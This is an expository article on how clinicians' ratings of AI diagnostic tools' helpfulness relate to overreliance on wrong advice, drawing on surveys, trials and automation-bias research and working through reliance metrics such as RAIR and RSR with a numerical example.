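# Perceived Helpfulness of AI Diagnostic Support and Its Link to Overreliance

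## AI diagnostic support, perceived helpfulness and overreliance

AI diagnostic support is software that suggests a diagnosis, or a finding such as a suspicious spot on a scan, to a person who makes the final decision, usually a clinician (a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant). To judge how well the software works, hospitals and researchers often ask clinicians how helpful they found it. Their answer is the software's perceived helpfulness. Researchers can also look at what clinicians did with the suggestions, particularly how often they overrelied on the software by following a wrong one. A clinician who gives a high rating may have improved their diagnoses, stopped checking the software's suggestions, or both.

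The final decision rests with a human by professional policy as well as by definition. In August 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, issued a framework insisting that doctors remain central to patient care, as reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). Human review protects patients only if the reviewer sometimes overrules the AI, and does so in the right cases.

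### The tools and how many doctors use them

An image classifier takes a medical image and returns a label or a score. In breast screening, it can analyze a mammogram and propose a BI-RADS category, which radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. Category 2 means a benign finding, and category 4 means a finding suspicious enough for a biopsy. The radiologist sees the same image and can form a view of it before or after seeing the proposed category.

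OpenEvidence, the language-model assistant that has spread fastest among US doctors, searches medical journals and guidelines to answer typed questions in prose, with links to its sources. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* reports that physicians use it to double-check diagnoses, among other things, and that one doctor used it to confirm that a suspected spinal fracture called for a CT scan and not an X-ray. Doctors ask it diagnostic questions even though the company's legal notice, quoted in Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026), states that the service is not meant as a diagnostic platform or a substitute for professional judgement.

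Other tools record the consultation itself. If a patient describes a burning pain in the chest that comes on after meals, the software transcribes the conversation and drafts the visit note, which the doctor edits and signs. This work is clerical as long as the draft only repeats what the doctor said aloud. Once the draft adds "probable reflux" or lists other causes to rule out, the software is giving diagnostic support, and the doctor sees the suggestion as a line in her own unsigned note. Doximity, a professional network for US clinicians, surveyed 3,151 physician members between November 2025 and January 2026, and TechTarget's *Survey* reported that 29% used AI for voice-based documentation. That figure does not show how many of those doctors also receive suggested diagnoses.

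In early 2026, 17% of the 1,342 physicians who answered a question on uses of AI said they had brought "assistive diagnosis" into their practice, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The share was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024, according to the American Medical Association's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*. Among physicians who considered assistive diagnosis relevant to their work, 45% either had it already or expected to have it within the year.

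The AMA's headline figure is much larger, at 81%, but it combines the 72% of physicians who named at least one use with the 9% who were unsure what AI their practice offered. Most of the named uses are paperwork and reading. For example, 39% of physicians use AI to summarise research and standards of care.

The 17% may be too low. The AMA's published report does not define assistive diagnosis, so a doctor who asks a language model what might cause a patient's rash could reasonably tick "summaries of medical research" instead. Records of what doctors type into OpenEvidence do not depend on how doctors label their own habits. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed about 270 million queries from about 950,000 US clinicians. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study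 Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*.

Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of physicians' queries and 17.3% of nurse practitioners', as TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reported; treatment and management drew more than twice the physicians' share. By June 2026 the average user was sending 39.5 queries a month. If the diagnostic share held steady, clinicians were putting roughly four million diagnostic questions a month to this one product. (OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, though it did not fund the work.)

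### What perceived helpfulness is, and what it is not

Perceived helpfulness is a user's judgement of how much the AI helped. Many researchers call it "perceived usefulness". Users normally rate it on a scale, sometimes after a single case and sometimes after weeks of work with the tool. The rating is good evidence about the user's experience, but determining whether the diagnosis improved requires comparing it with what the patient turned out to have.

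Perceived helpfulness is easy to confuse with related ideas such as trust and satisfaction. Trust is the user's expectation that the tool will serve them well on future cases. The AMA's survey question about how physicians anticipate AI will affect their "diagnostic ability" is closer to trust than to helpfulness, since a doctor can answer it without ever having used a diagnostic tool. Satisfaction is broader and includes speed, price and ease of use. Paul Sax, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital, described searching with OpenEvidence as "frictionless", as Mint reported. That is praise for how little effort the search takes, and it could apply even if the answer were wrong.

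A doctor's confidence in her own diagnosis is about the patient, not the tool. If she suspects a blood clot in the lung and the software suggests the same, her diagnosis does not change, but she becomes surer of it. She may well rate the software as helpful for that reason alone. If both were wrong, she would feel just as sure and have the same reason to rate it highly.

Reliance is whether a user follows or rejects the software's advice, which may not match how helpful she finds the software. A doctor may reject the leading suggestion but still call the software helpful because a lower-ranked suggestion reminded her of a test she had forgotten to order. Another may accept a suggestion at the end of a long shift, mostly to be finished, and say afterwards that the software added nothing. Researchers who record only reliance or only perceived helpfulness therefore have to guess at the other.

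Automation researchers separated some of these questions long before language models. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka asked people who had used an automated monitoring aid whether it had helped them respond more accurately and, separately, how accurate they thought it was.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

The terms used to describe misplaced reliance on machines come from research on cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described four ways people deal with automation. "Use" is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system poorly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect or underuse. "Abuse" occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with the result.

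Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of overreliance on automation and of its opposite. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A US Army report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), *A Framework of Automation Use*, describes misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as under-using it.

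Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to false alarms, which are a risk when designers overlook how rare the target event is. The same problem arises in screening. Suppose 5 people in 1,000 have a cancer, and software flags all 5 but also flags 5% of the healthy people. The clinic gets about 50 false alarms along with the 5 true ones. A doctor who learns to dismiss the alarms is responding sensibly to most of them, but will eventually dismiss one for a real cancer.

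In diagnosis, overreliance means following wrong AI advice, especially when the clinician would have been right alone. Underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice when the clinician is wrong. Both terms describe what happened in a case, and neither implies carelessness. If a tool is right more often than the clinician, following it on a doubtful case can be reasonable even if its advice turns out to be wrong.

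Automation bias is one cause of overreliance. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A radiologist might make a commission error by taking a biopsy of harmless tissue that the software marked, or an omission error by overlooking a tumour on a scan that the software passed as clear. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine labels a case as normal.

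According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, medical writers borrowed the term "automation bias" from aviation. They use it loosely. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* stays close to the original meaning, which covers errors of commission and omission. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* uses automation bias as a synonym for overreliance and emphasizes cases where clinicians reverse their own correct decisions. It seems better to distinguish automation bias, the tendency, from overreliance, the outcome, because a doctor can follow wrong advice for reasons that have little to do with machines as such. She may know little about the disease, or her department may expect her to justify every departure from the software.

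### Four combinations of right and wrong

In each case, the clinician's unaided diagnosis and the AI's diagnosis can each be right or wrong. Good use of the AI's advice depends on which combination occurs.

| Clinician alone | AI | Good use of the advice | The failure to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keep the diagnosis and move on | Needless doubt or extra tests |
| Wrong | Right | Change to the AI's diagnosis | Underreliance: the error stands |
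| Right | Wrong | Keep one's own diagnosis | Overreliance: a correct diagnosis is lost |
| Wrong | Wrong | Settle on neither and look for more evidence | Adopting the AI's error, or taking agreement as proof |

Only the middle two rows give the clinician a choice between a right answer and a wrong one, and the usual formulas for reliance use those rows. The last row is harder to classify because a doctor who swaps her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice but has not lost a correct answer. If the two wrong answers differ, the disagreement at least gives her a reason to order another test, but if they match, the exchange gives her no reason to look further.

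In *A Perspective from a Case Conference on Comparing the Diagnostic Process*, Harada, Shimizu and colleagues (2020) describe a case conference in Tokyo where a physician was right and the diagnostic software was wrong. The patient was a 71-year-old man with chronic lung disease who could drink but not eat solid food. Physicians in the audience chose four keywords, including "dysphagia" (difficulty swallowing), and entered them into Isabel, a program that turns symptoms into a list of possible diagnoses. Its main suggestions included heart disease, lymphoma and a lung tumour. The physician working without the software noticed that the symptoms affected several organs and that the patient was breathing only nine times a minute. He ranked hormonal failure first, and tests confirmed a disorder of the pituitary gland.

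The physician reasoned separately from the program, so he was unlikely to defer to it. A less experienced doctor with Isabel's list might have spent days looking for a tumour. When "dysphagia" was removed from the keywords, Isabel did list hormonal disorders, including the adrenal insufficiency the physician had suspected. Removing one word made the program helpful for the same patient. The row of the table therefore depends on the case and how the clinician phrased the question, as well as on the software.

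### Why a deserved good rating gives no warning

Clinicians do not know which row they are in until later, if they ever find out. In the meantime, their general opinion of the tool is one of the few guides they have.

Suppose that a doctor working alone is right on 80 cases in 100, that the AI is right on 90, and that their mistakes are independent. (This is a simplification, since real mistakes tend to cluster on hard cases.) Both are right on 72 cases, only the AI on 18, only the doctor on 8, and neither on 2. A doctor who always follows the AI gets 90 right instead of 80, so she has good reason to rate it highly, but she also gives up 8 correct diagnoses of her own. Her high rating is accurate across the 100 cases, but it is just as high in the 8 where the AI's advice does harm.

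A tool that is usually right deserves a good rating, but that rating does not help the doctor when the tool is wrong, and it may even hurt. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points out that making the software more accurate, the obvious remedy, reduces errors overall but increases automation bias, which leaves clinicians less able to catch the errors that remain. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* similarly holds that people are least likely to catch a mistake when the system has been generally reliable and they are busy and near the end of a shift. Clinicians need to know what the system can and cannot do, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, which draws on work by Lee and colleagues, and more trust cannot replace that knowledge.

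Companies that sell these tools tend to treat doctors' approval as a sign of accuracy. "Physicians do not return to tools that fail them," OpenEvidence (2026) said in a press release that presented daily use as something a product earns by being accurate. Doctors would surely abandon a tool that was wrong most of the time, but the argument assumes that they notice the failures, and a doctor who has accepted a wrong diagnosis may not find out for months.

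Even if clinicians rated the software's helpfulness for each case, their ratings would probably reveal little overreliance. They could only mark the software down for wrong advice they recognised, and clinicians who recognise wrong advice usually don't follow it.

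## How clinicians rate helpfulness

### A scale built to predict use

The best-known questionnaire on perceived usefulness comes from research on workplace software. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) proposed that whether people take up a program depends largely on how useful they think it is for their job and how easy they think it is to use. This became known as the Technology Acceptance Model, and its questionnaire has six questions on each belief. In one usefulness item, reproduced in MeasuringU's *Measuring Usefulness*, respondents judge on a 7-point scale whether the product "would enable me to accomplish tasks more quickly".

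Davis tested the questions on 152 users of four programs. Usefulness scores correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they currently used a program and at 0.85 with how much they predicted they would use it (1 would be a perfect match). Ease-of-use scores correlated less strongly with current use, at 0.45. All of these usage figures were self-reported. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* later measured people's actual use of an email system instead.

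The outcome measured was still use, which is reasonable for email because an email program doesn't give advice. A diagnostic tool gives advice that could be wrong, and a high score on Davis's scale doesn't show whether doctors were right to believe that advice. A high score does suggest that doctors will keep using the tool, which is useful to a hospital deciding whether to pay for it.

The usefulness scale has a reliability of 0.98 out of 1, which means that people answer its six questions consistently. Doctors can answer consistently even if their view of the tool is mistaken.

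### The acute-care survey

Hospital researchers still draw on Davis's model. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. Most worked in intensive care or emergency medicine. The study came out in October 2026, but the clinicians answered between February and April 2025, before much of the recent growth in medical AI.

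Clinicians rated six statements on a 5-point scale as a proxy for perceived usefulness. Of these clinicians, 63% agreed that AI makes care more efficient, 56% that it improves the accuracy of decisions, and 47% that it provides reliable insights. Those who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, which is the usual reason for averaging such answers into one score. But the average would hide the gap between efficiency and reliability, which would matter to a hospital worried about wrong diagnoses.

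The clinicians also picked an overall description of AI's role. Most (54%) chose "helpful but supplementary", 23% chose "transformative and essential", 19% were neutral or uncertain, and 4% thought AI potentially disruptive. Only 22 of the 57 had ever used AI in clinical practice, so the other 35 could only judge how helpful they expected it to be.

In the survey, 79% agreed that overreliance poses risks to patients. The survey can't show whether these clinicians guard against it themselves, because Darla and colleagues worked with opinions, mock alerts and hypothetical scenarios, and nobody received wrong advice on a real patient. The statement is also hard to disagree with, since "overreliance" already means relying too much. A doctor can also agree with it while thinking mainly of colleagues. One intensive care physician, for example, worried in an interview about other people "treating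 what AI says as golden".

A nurse in the same interviews said they trusted AI only 50% and worked through the reasoning regardless. This may well be true, but to check it, researchers would have to give the nurse wrong AI advice during a busy shift and record whether the nurse followed it.

### Single questions and rankings

Many experiments replace the six-item scale with a single question. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had people rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with "I find the information provided by the AI helpful for making movie sentiment judgments". A medical version would only need to name a different task. Separate items covered whether the AI made the task easier and whether the person would feel comfortable using it. Lai and colleagues reported the three answers separately because the items were less established than the workload questions they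 had taken from NASA.

In Lai and colleagues' first experiment, helpfulness ratings rose without any clear change in performance. The experiment asked 118 members of the public to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Some participants first told the system which words mattered to them, and it then greyed out the parts of its explanations that didn't fit. These participants rated the AI as more helpful than did those who saw the ordinary explanations. The experiment found no significant difference in accuracy or in how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, but most mistakes fell on two of the 20 reviews, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Lai and colleagues attribute some of the higher ratings to the chance to give input. People may think better of a tool they helped set up.

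Researchers can also ask clinicians to choose between designs. Darla and colleagues showed 11 interviewees pairs of mock alerts about intravenous fluids. Ten preferred an alert they could accept or decline over one that changed the order automatically, and eight preferred the version that didn't mention AI. Such comparisons avoid the problem of people who rate everything a 4. But the preferred design may still be poor, and because each pair differed in several ways, it's hard to tell which feature the interviewees liked. Darla and colleagues warn that clinicians may overlook or put off the optional alerts they prefer.

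*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) estimated how much each of seven scores contributed to evaluators' rankings of AI diagnostic outputs. Perceived clinical acceptability had the largest weight (0.58), followed by the logic of the AI's questions (0.44). Diagnostic accuracy had a weight of 0.36. The standard errors for acceptability and accuracy were both 0.08, so the gap between them is suggestive rather than certain. Still, an output could apparently rank above one with a better diagnosis because it looked like something a sensible doctor would write.

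### What goes into one score

A doctor who rates a tool 4 out of 5 for helpfulness has usually combined several judgements, and interviews are better than scores for identifying them. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya explained what they valued in AI Consult, a tool inside their electronic records. Twenty said it complemented their own decisions with extra insights and feedback on diagnosis, history-taking or treatment. Thirteen valued its prompts about overlooked steps, abnormal vital signs or other treatments, and eight said they learned from it.

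Clinicians can reasonably call a diagnostic tool helpful for reasons besides correct diagnoses. A reminder to recheck a patient's blood pressure may do some good even if the tool's diagnosis is wrong. A nurse may also be grateful to learn something from the tool, whether or not it helps the current patient.

Helpfulness ratings also reflect reassurance. An emergency physician in Atlanta told Darla and colleagues that the ideal AI would "reinforce what I already thought, or help me think in a new way". The same score covers both kinds of help, but only the second can correct a mistaken diagnosis.

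Speed and convenience also affect how clinicians rate helpfulness. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a five-day pilot of an AI assistant, physicians and medical students rated time efficiency and decision support separately, and liked both. Their main complaints included slow responses and answers that weren't specific enough. A single helpfulness score would probably rise if the same medical answers arrived in half the time.

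### A trial that separated the ratings

In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of several of these qualities alongside an independent measure of the work. Their randomised trial at a hospital in Haifa included 200 patients who needed tests of the electrical activity in their nerves and muscles. Physicians wrote the reports as usual for half the patients and revised drafts from an AI system for the other half. The system consisted of several copies of a GPT-4o-class language model, each with its own task, which exchanged messages until they converged on a draft.

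Three physicians did this work, switching between the two groups from day to day. At the end they rated the AI.

| What the physicians rated | Average out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Improved the quality of their reports | 4.0 |
| Made their work feel more professional | 4.0 |
| Trust in its findings and diagnostic suggestions | 3.7 |
| Helpfulness of working with it | 3.3 |
| Efficiency | 2.0 |
| Ease of use | 1.7 |
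| Reduced workload | 1.7 |

Physicians gave the tool a lukewarm 3.3 for helpfulness. They thought it improved their reports but found it miserable to use, which they blamed on the interface and the lack of a connection to their reporting software. A survey that asked only about helpfulness would not have separated these two opinions.

The 4.0 for quality is more surprising, because the physicians believed that the AI had improved their reports but blinded scoring showed no improvement. Three specialists scored the findings and the diagnosis without knowing how each report was produced. Reports that physicians wrote with the AI averaged 0.94 out of 1, the same as reports physicians wrote alone. The AI's unedited drafts averaged 0.70.

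One possible explanation is that the scoring left little room for improvement, since physicians working alone already scored close to the maximum. Gorenshtein and colleagues also say their sample was too small to detect a significant difference. The physicians may also have been thinking of something the score didn't cover. Their AI-assisted reports were longer, averaging 93 words against 77, and more often recommended further care. A physician could see that as better quality even if the diagnosis was the same.

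The physicians don't seem to have followed the AI blindly. In its drafts, the AI misclassified the tests of 7 of 100 patients, calling five abnormal tests normal and two normal tests abnormal. The physicians cut the drafts by more than half and removed most of the recommendations, and their final reports matched the other group's in quality. In this trial, then, a good quality rating went along with heavy correction. The trial can't show how often the AI led a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis, because the physicians didn't record their own diagnoses before reading the drafts.

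Gorenshtein and colleagues also found no link between physicians' satisfaction with the AI and how much revision its drafts needed. If that held generally, it would mean that clinicians don't rate a tool lower when they have to fix its mistakes. But the comparison included only three physicians, who can be ranked in only six ways, so even a perfect match between satisfaction and revision would occur by chance one time in six. The trial had almost no chance of detecting a link, so not finding one is very weak evidence that none exists.

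### When clinicians answer, and which ones do

The Haifa physicians also filled in a short form after each report about how much they had to revise and reword it, how usable it was and how much they trusted it. Rating each case lets researchers later compare the rating with whether the AI was right, and some experiments on explanations for chest X-rays collect usefulness ratings this way. However, it adds work, and a clinician who has to fill in a form after every patient may start ticking the same box each time.

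A single rating at the end is easier to collect. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, physicians rated usefulness on a 5-point scale after completing all their cases. Such a rating depends on memory, which is selective. A doctor looking back over ten patients will probably remember a rare disease that the software caught, but is less likely to remember a wrong suggestion that she accepted without noticing the error. Researchers also can't tell from her overall rating how she would have rated the good and bad advice separately.

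Some participants also never give a rating. In the DR. INFO pilot, 16 of the 29 participants completed the final evaluation, which produced a Net Promoter Score of 81.2. This score is the percentage of promoters, who rate their likelihood of recommending a product at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage of detractors, who rate it at 6 or below. Among 16 people, 81.2 means 13 more promoters than detractors. The researchers also gave a more cautious figure of 44.8, which divides that difference by all 29 participants and so amounts to treating the missing participants as neutral. If all 13 missing participants had been detractors, the score would have been zero. They probably weren't all detractors, but people who dislike a tool have less reason to finish a study of it.

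Clinicians who are enthusiastic about AI are also more likely to start a survey about it. For *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues (2025) surveyed German physicians in 2021 and found that 90% were willing to call AI an aid for medical staff. Of the 1,492 people who visited the survey link, 659 agreed to take part and 498 gave usable answers. Almost 95% of those 498 said they were interested in AI, surely a higher share than among German physicians as a whole. Interest matters because enthusiasm rose steeply with familiarity. When the researchers ranked respondents from least to most enthusiastic, physicians who were very familiar with AI tools had an average rank of 324, compared with 170 for those who weren't familiar. The Atlanta survey has a similar weakness, because clinicians volunteered through mailing lists, flyers and word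 of mouth, and Darla and colleagues couldn't calculate a response rate.

In small studies, good ratings are also much easier to obtain than evidence about accuracy. The clinicians in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) gave high marks to features such as a chart of the patient's risk over time, but the researchers could compare diagnostic accuracy for only eight of them. Accuracy was 10% higher with the AI, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.619), so the study does not show whether the AI improved or worsened their diagnoses.

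Developers often run the evaluations of their own tools. Several members of the Haifa team had built the AI system, and one of them, Khateb, was among the three specialists who scored the reports. In Atlanta, several of the researchers were also running a trial of the AI that the mock alerts came from. Clinicians may rate a tool more generously if they know the people behind it, although the physicians in Haifa still rated ease of use at only 1.7, and the AI showed no advantage in the blinded scoring there. Developer involvement is a bigger concern when a study has only ratings.

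### How few studies of reliance record usefulness

The obvious remedy is to measure helpfulness and reliance in the same experiment. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed studies of how people use AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that this is uncommon. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on the AI when they should have. Eight of these recorded people's confidence in their decisions, and only four recorded how useful or helpful people found the AI.

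None of the four studies tested clinicians; all used crowd workers, who are members of the public paid to complete short tasks online. The tasks included loan approvals, university admissions and logic puzzles, and the closest to medicine was choosing drug prescriptions. The review included one study of medical diagnosis, by Cabitza and colleagues, which was also the only one of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis listed as testing a system's actual users, but it doesn't appear among those with a usefulness rating.

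The true number is probably somewhat higher. Raees and Papangelis searched for terms common in computer science, such as "over-reliance" and "appropriate reliance", so they could have missed medical papers about "automation bias". They also excluded work that wasn't peer reviewed. Even where both measures exist, they caution against substituting one for the other, because people can think highly of a system that tends to agree with them, whether or not it is right.

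## How overreliance is measured

To measure overreliance, researchers need to know what the AI advised, what the clinician decided and what the patient had. Asking clinicians how much they rely on the AI is easier but gives only a rough measure. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reports of their reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, which means the reports accounted for about 18% of the variation. Even accurate reports would not show whether the AI was right when people followed it.

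For the weakest measures of behaviour, researchers need only the clinician's final diagnosis. For the strongest, they also need the diagnosis the clinician would have made alone. To see how much this matters, suppose a group of clinicians diagnoses 1,000 cases, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's advice.

| Who was right at first | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both the clinician and the AI | 620 |
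| Only the clinician | 80 |
| Only the AI | 230 |
| Neither | 70 |

Working alone, the clinicians diagnose 700 of 1,000 cases correctly, and the AI diagnoses 850 correctly. After seeing the AI's advice, the clinicians adopt its correct diagnosis in 184 of the 230 cases where only the AI was right, and its wrong diagnosis in 48 of the 80 cases where only they were right. For simplicity, we assume that the clinicians and the AI made the same mistake whenever both were wrong, and that clinicians never change a diagnosis the AI agrees with.

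### Agreement with wrong advice

The simplest measure is how often the final diagnosis matches the AI's when the AI is wrong:

**Agreement with wrong advice = final diagnoses that match a wrong suggestion ÷ all wrong suggestions**

The AI is wrong on 150 of the 1,000 cases, and the clinicians' final answers agree with it on 118 of them, or 78.7%. This rate overstates the AI's influence, because in 70 of those 118 cases the clinicians had made the same mistake before they saw the advice. They would have matched 46.7% of the wrong suggestions without seeing them.

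Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider the major disadvantage of measuring agreement to be that it doesn't show whether the AI's advice caused an error. If a doctor and the AI both miss a cancer, the final record doesn't show whether the advice led her to abandon the right diagnosis or she would have missed the cancer anyway. They think the difference matters ethically as well as statistically. It also matters to a hospital deciding what to fix, since a doctor who misses cancers on her own may need training in reading scans, and changing how the AI's advice is displayed may do little for her.

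How often a person agrees with an AI's advice overall does not show how often they follow it when it is wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, imagine an AI that is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions and a person who follows it 7 times, an agreement rate of 70%. If she follows the seven correct suggestions and overrules the three wrong ones, she gets all 10 decisions right. If she follows all three wrong suggestions and overrules three correct ones, she still agrees 70% of the time but gets only 4 right.

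Final accuracy is an unreliable measure of how well a person judges an AI's advice. If an AI is right 70% of the time on cases with two possible diagnoses, a person who followed 70% of its suggestions at random would be right about 58% of the time on average. If she started following every suggestion, her accuracy would rise by 12 points to 70%, even though she had become no better at spotting the AI's mistakes and had stopped overruling any of them.

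*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) scored people on how often they followed correct suggestions or overruled wrong ones. Adding explanations raised this combined score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overruled 40.0% of the wrong suggestions without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A researcher who saw only the combined score might have concluded that explanations helped people catch errors.

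### Switching to wrong advice

If researchers record a first diagnosis, they can look at whether people change their minds. The usual measure is the switch fraction, which Campagner (2026) defines in this way:

**Switch fraction = changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the person and the AI first disagreed**

The switch fraction doesn't count mistakes that the clinician and the AI share, because a clinician who already agrees with the AI has no answer to switch to. In the example, the clinicians disagree with the AI on 310 cases and switch to its answer on 232 of them, a switch fraction of 74.8%.

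Of those 232 switches, 184 were to a correct diagnosis and 48 to a wrong one, but any other mix of 232 switches would give the same switch fraction. If the clinicians had adopted all 230 of the AI's correct diagnoses and only 2 wrong ones, their accuracy would have been 92.8%. If they had adopted 152 correct diagnoses and all 80 wrong ones, it would have been 77.2%.

Researchers can solve this problem by counting only the switches to wrong advice, but then they have to decide what to divide by. The 48 lost diagnoses can produce four different rates:

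| The 48 lost diagnoses as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 4.8% |
| The 310 disagreements | 15.5% |
| The AI's 150 mistakes | 32.0% |
| The 80 cases where only the clinician was right | 60.0% |

All four are correct, and a paper could reasonably call any of them the rate of overreliance. Raees and Papangelis, for example, give a formula for overreliance that divides by the number of disagreements. The 4.8% is useful to a hospital that wants to know how many patients are affected. The 60.0% is better for judging how well clinicians resist bad advice, because it covers only the cases where they had already made a correct diagnosis.

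### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring good and bad switches separately, each as a share of the cases where it was possible. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the AI could correct the clinician, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those where it could mislead her:

**RAIR = changes to the AI's correct diagnosis ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first**

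**RSR = correct diagnoses the clinician kept ÷ cases where only the clinician was right at first**

In the example, RAIR is 184 ÷ 230, or 80%, and RSR is 32 ÷ 80, or 40%. The clinicians therefore underrely on the AI in 20% of the cases where it could have corrected them and overrely on it in 60% of the cases where it could have misled them.

Neither RAIR nor RSR is very informative alone, because a doctor who accepts every suggestion has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and a doctor who ignores every suggestion has the reverse. The same change to a tool can also improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only which features had influenced the AI, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation.

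Schemmer and colleagues tried out the two measures on 199 people recruited online. Participants judged whether each hotel review was genuine or fake, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Those who received plain advice without an explanation had an RSR of 71.9% but a RAIR of only 29.6%, which means they kept most of their wrong answers as well as most of their correct ones. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

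Participants also rated how much they trusted the AI. Those who trusted it more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so they gained more from its correct advice and lost more to its mistakes. Both links were small, and trust is not the same as perceived helpfulness. Still, this is what one would expect if a good opinion of an AI made people more willing to follow it in general but no better at telling when it was wrong.

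### How an AI can be helpful and misleading

In the 1,000-case example, the clinicians finish with 836 correct diagnoses: 620 that they and the AI both had right, 184 that they corrected by following the AI, and 32 that they kept when the AI was wrong. Their accuracy rises from 70.0% to 83.6%. The table compares this result with what the same clinicians would achieve with an RSR of 80%.

| | RSR of 40% | RSR of 80% |
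|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses gained | 184 | 184 |
| Correct diagnoses lost | 48 | 16 |
| Accuracy with the AI | 83.6% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 85.0% | 85.0% |

A clinician with an RSR of 40% who says the AI helped her is right, since she gained almost four correct diagnoses for each one she lost. But she also gave up most of the correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted.

Better feedback would not fully solve the problem. Suppose clinicians eventually learned how every case turned out and rated the AI strictly by how many correct diagnoses it added overall. Clinicians with an RSR of 40% would credit it with 136, and those with an RSR of 80% would credit it with 168. The first group's overreliance would be three times as high (60% against 20%), but both groups would have good reason to call the AI very helpful.

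With an RSR of 40%, the clinicians also do worse than the AI would have done alone. Schemmer and colleagues give a simple test for this. The clinician and the AI together beat the AI alone if:

**RSR × cases where only the clinician was right > (1 − RAIR) × cases where only the AI was right**

Clinicians make more correct diagnoses than the AI if they avoid more AI mistakes by trusting themselves than they wrongly reject correct suggestions. With an RSR of 40%, they avoid 32 mistakes but reject 46 correct suggestions, so they make 14 fewer correct diagnoses than the AI. With an RSR of 80% and the same 46 rejections, they avoid 64 mistakes and make 18 more correct diagnoses than the AI. They would match the AI at an RSR of 57.5%.

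A hospital that keeps clinicians in charge as a safeguard would want to know whether they rely on the AI appropriately. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. A formula given by Campagner is stricter, requiring both relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) to be perfect, which no group of clinicians is likely to achieve on hard cases.

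All of these calculations weight every diagnosis equally. If most of the 184 gains involved harmless rashes and several of the 48 losses involved cancers, the AI could raise accuracy by 13.6 points and still leave patients worse off.

### Limits of asking for a first answer

RAIR and RSR require an initial diagnosis, and asking for one can change how people treat the AI's advice. A doctor who has already made a diagnosis has thought about the case and may be reluctant to change her mind. Schemmer and colleagues note that deciding alone first might reduce overreliance, and they suspect that it contributed to the low RAIR in their own experiment. In a clinic, doctors often see the AI's suggestion before they have formed a view, so RSR is probably lower there than in experiments. Most of the evidence has this weakness, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people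 to decide before they saw the advice.

RSR also depends on few cases. In the example, only 80 of the 1,000 cases count towards it, so a clinician who diagnosed 50 cases would see about 4 that count. Researchers can get enough mistakes to study by choosing more cases that the AI gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate in general, but they picked reviews so that it was right on only half of those in the experiment. People may be more suspicious of an AI that is wrong half the time than of one that is rarely wrong, so an RSR from such an experiment may not apply to a more reliable tool in daily use.

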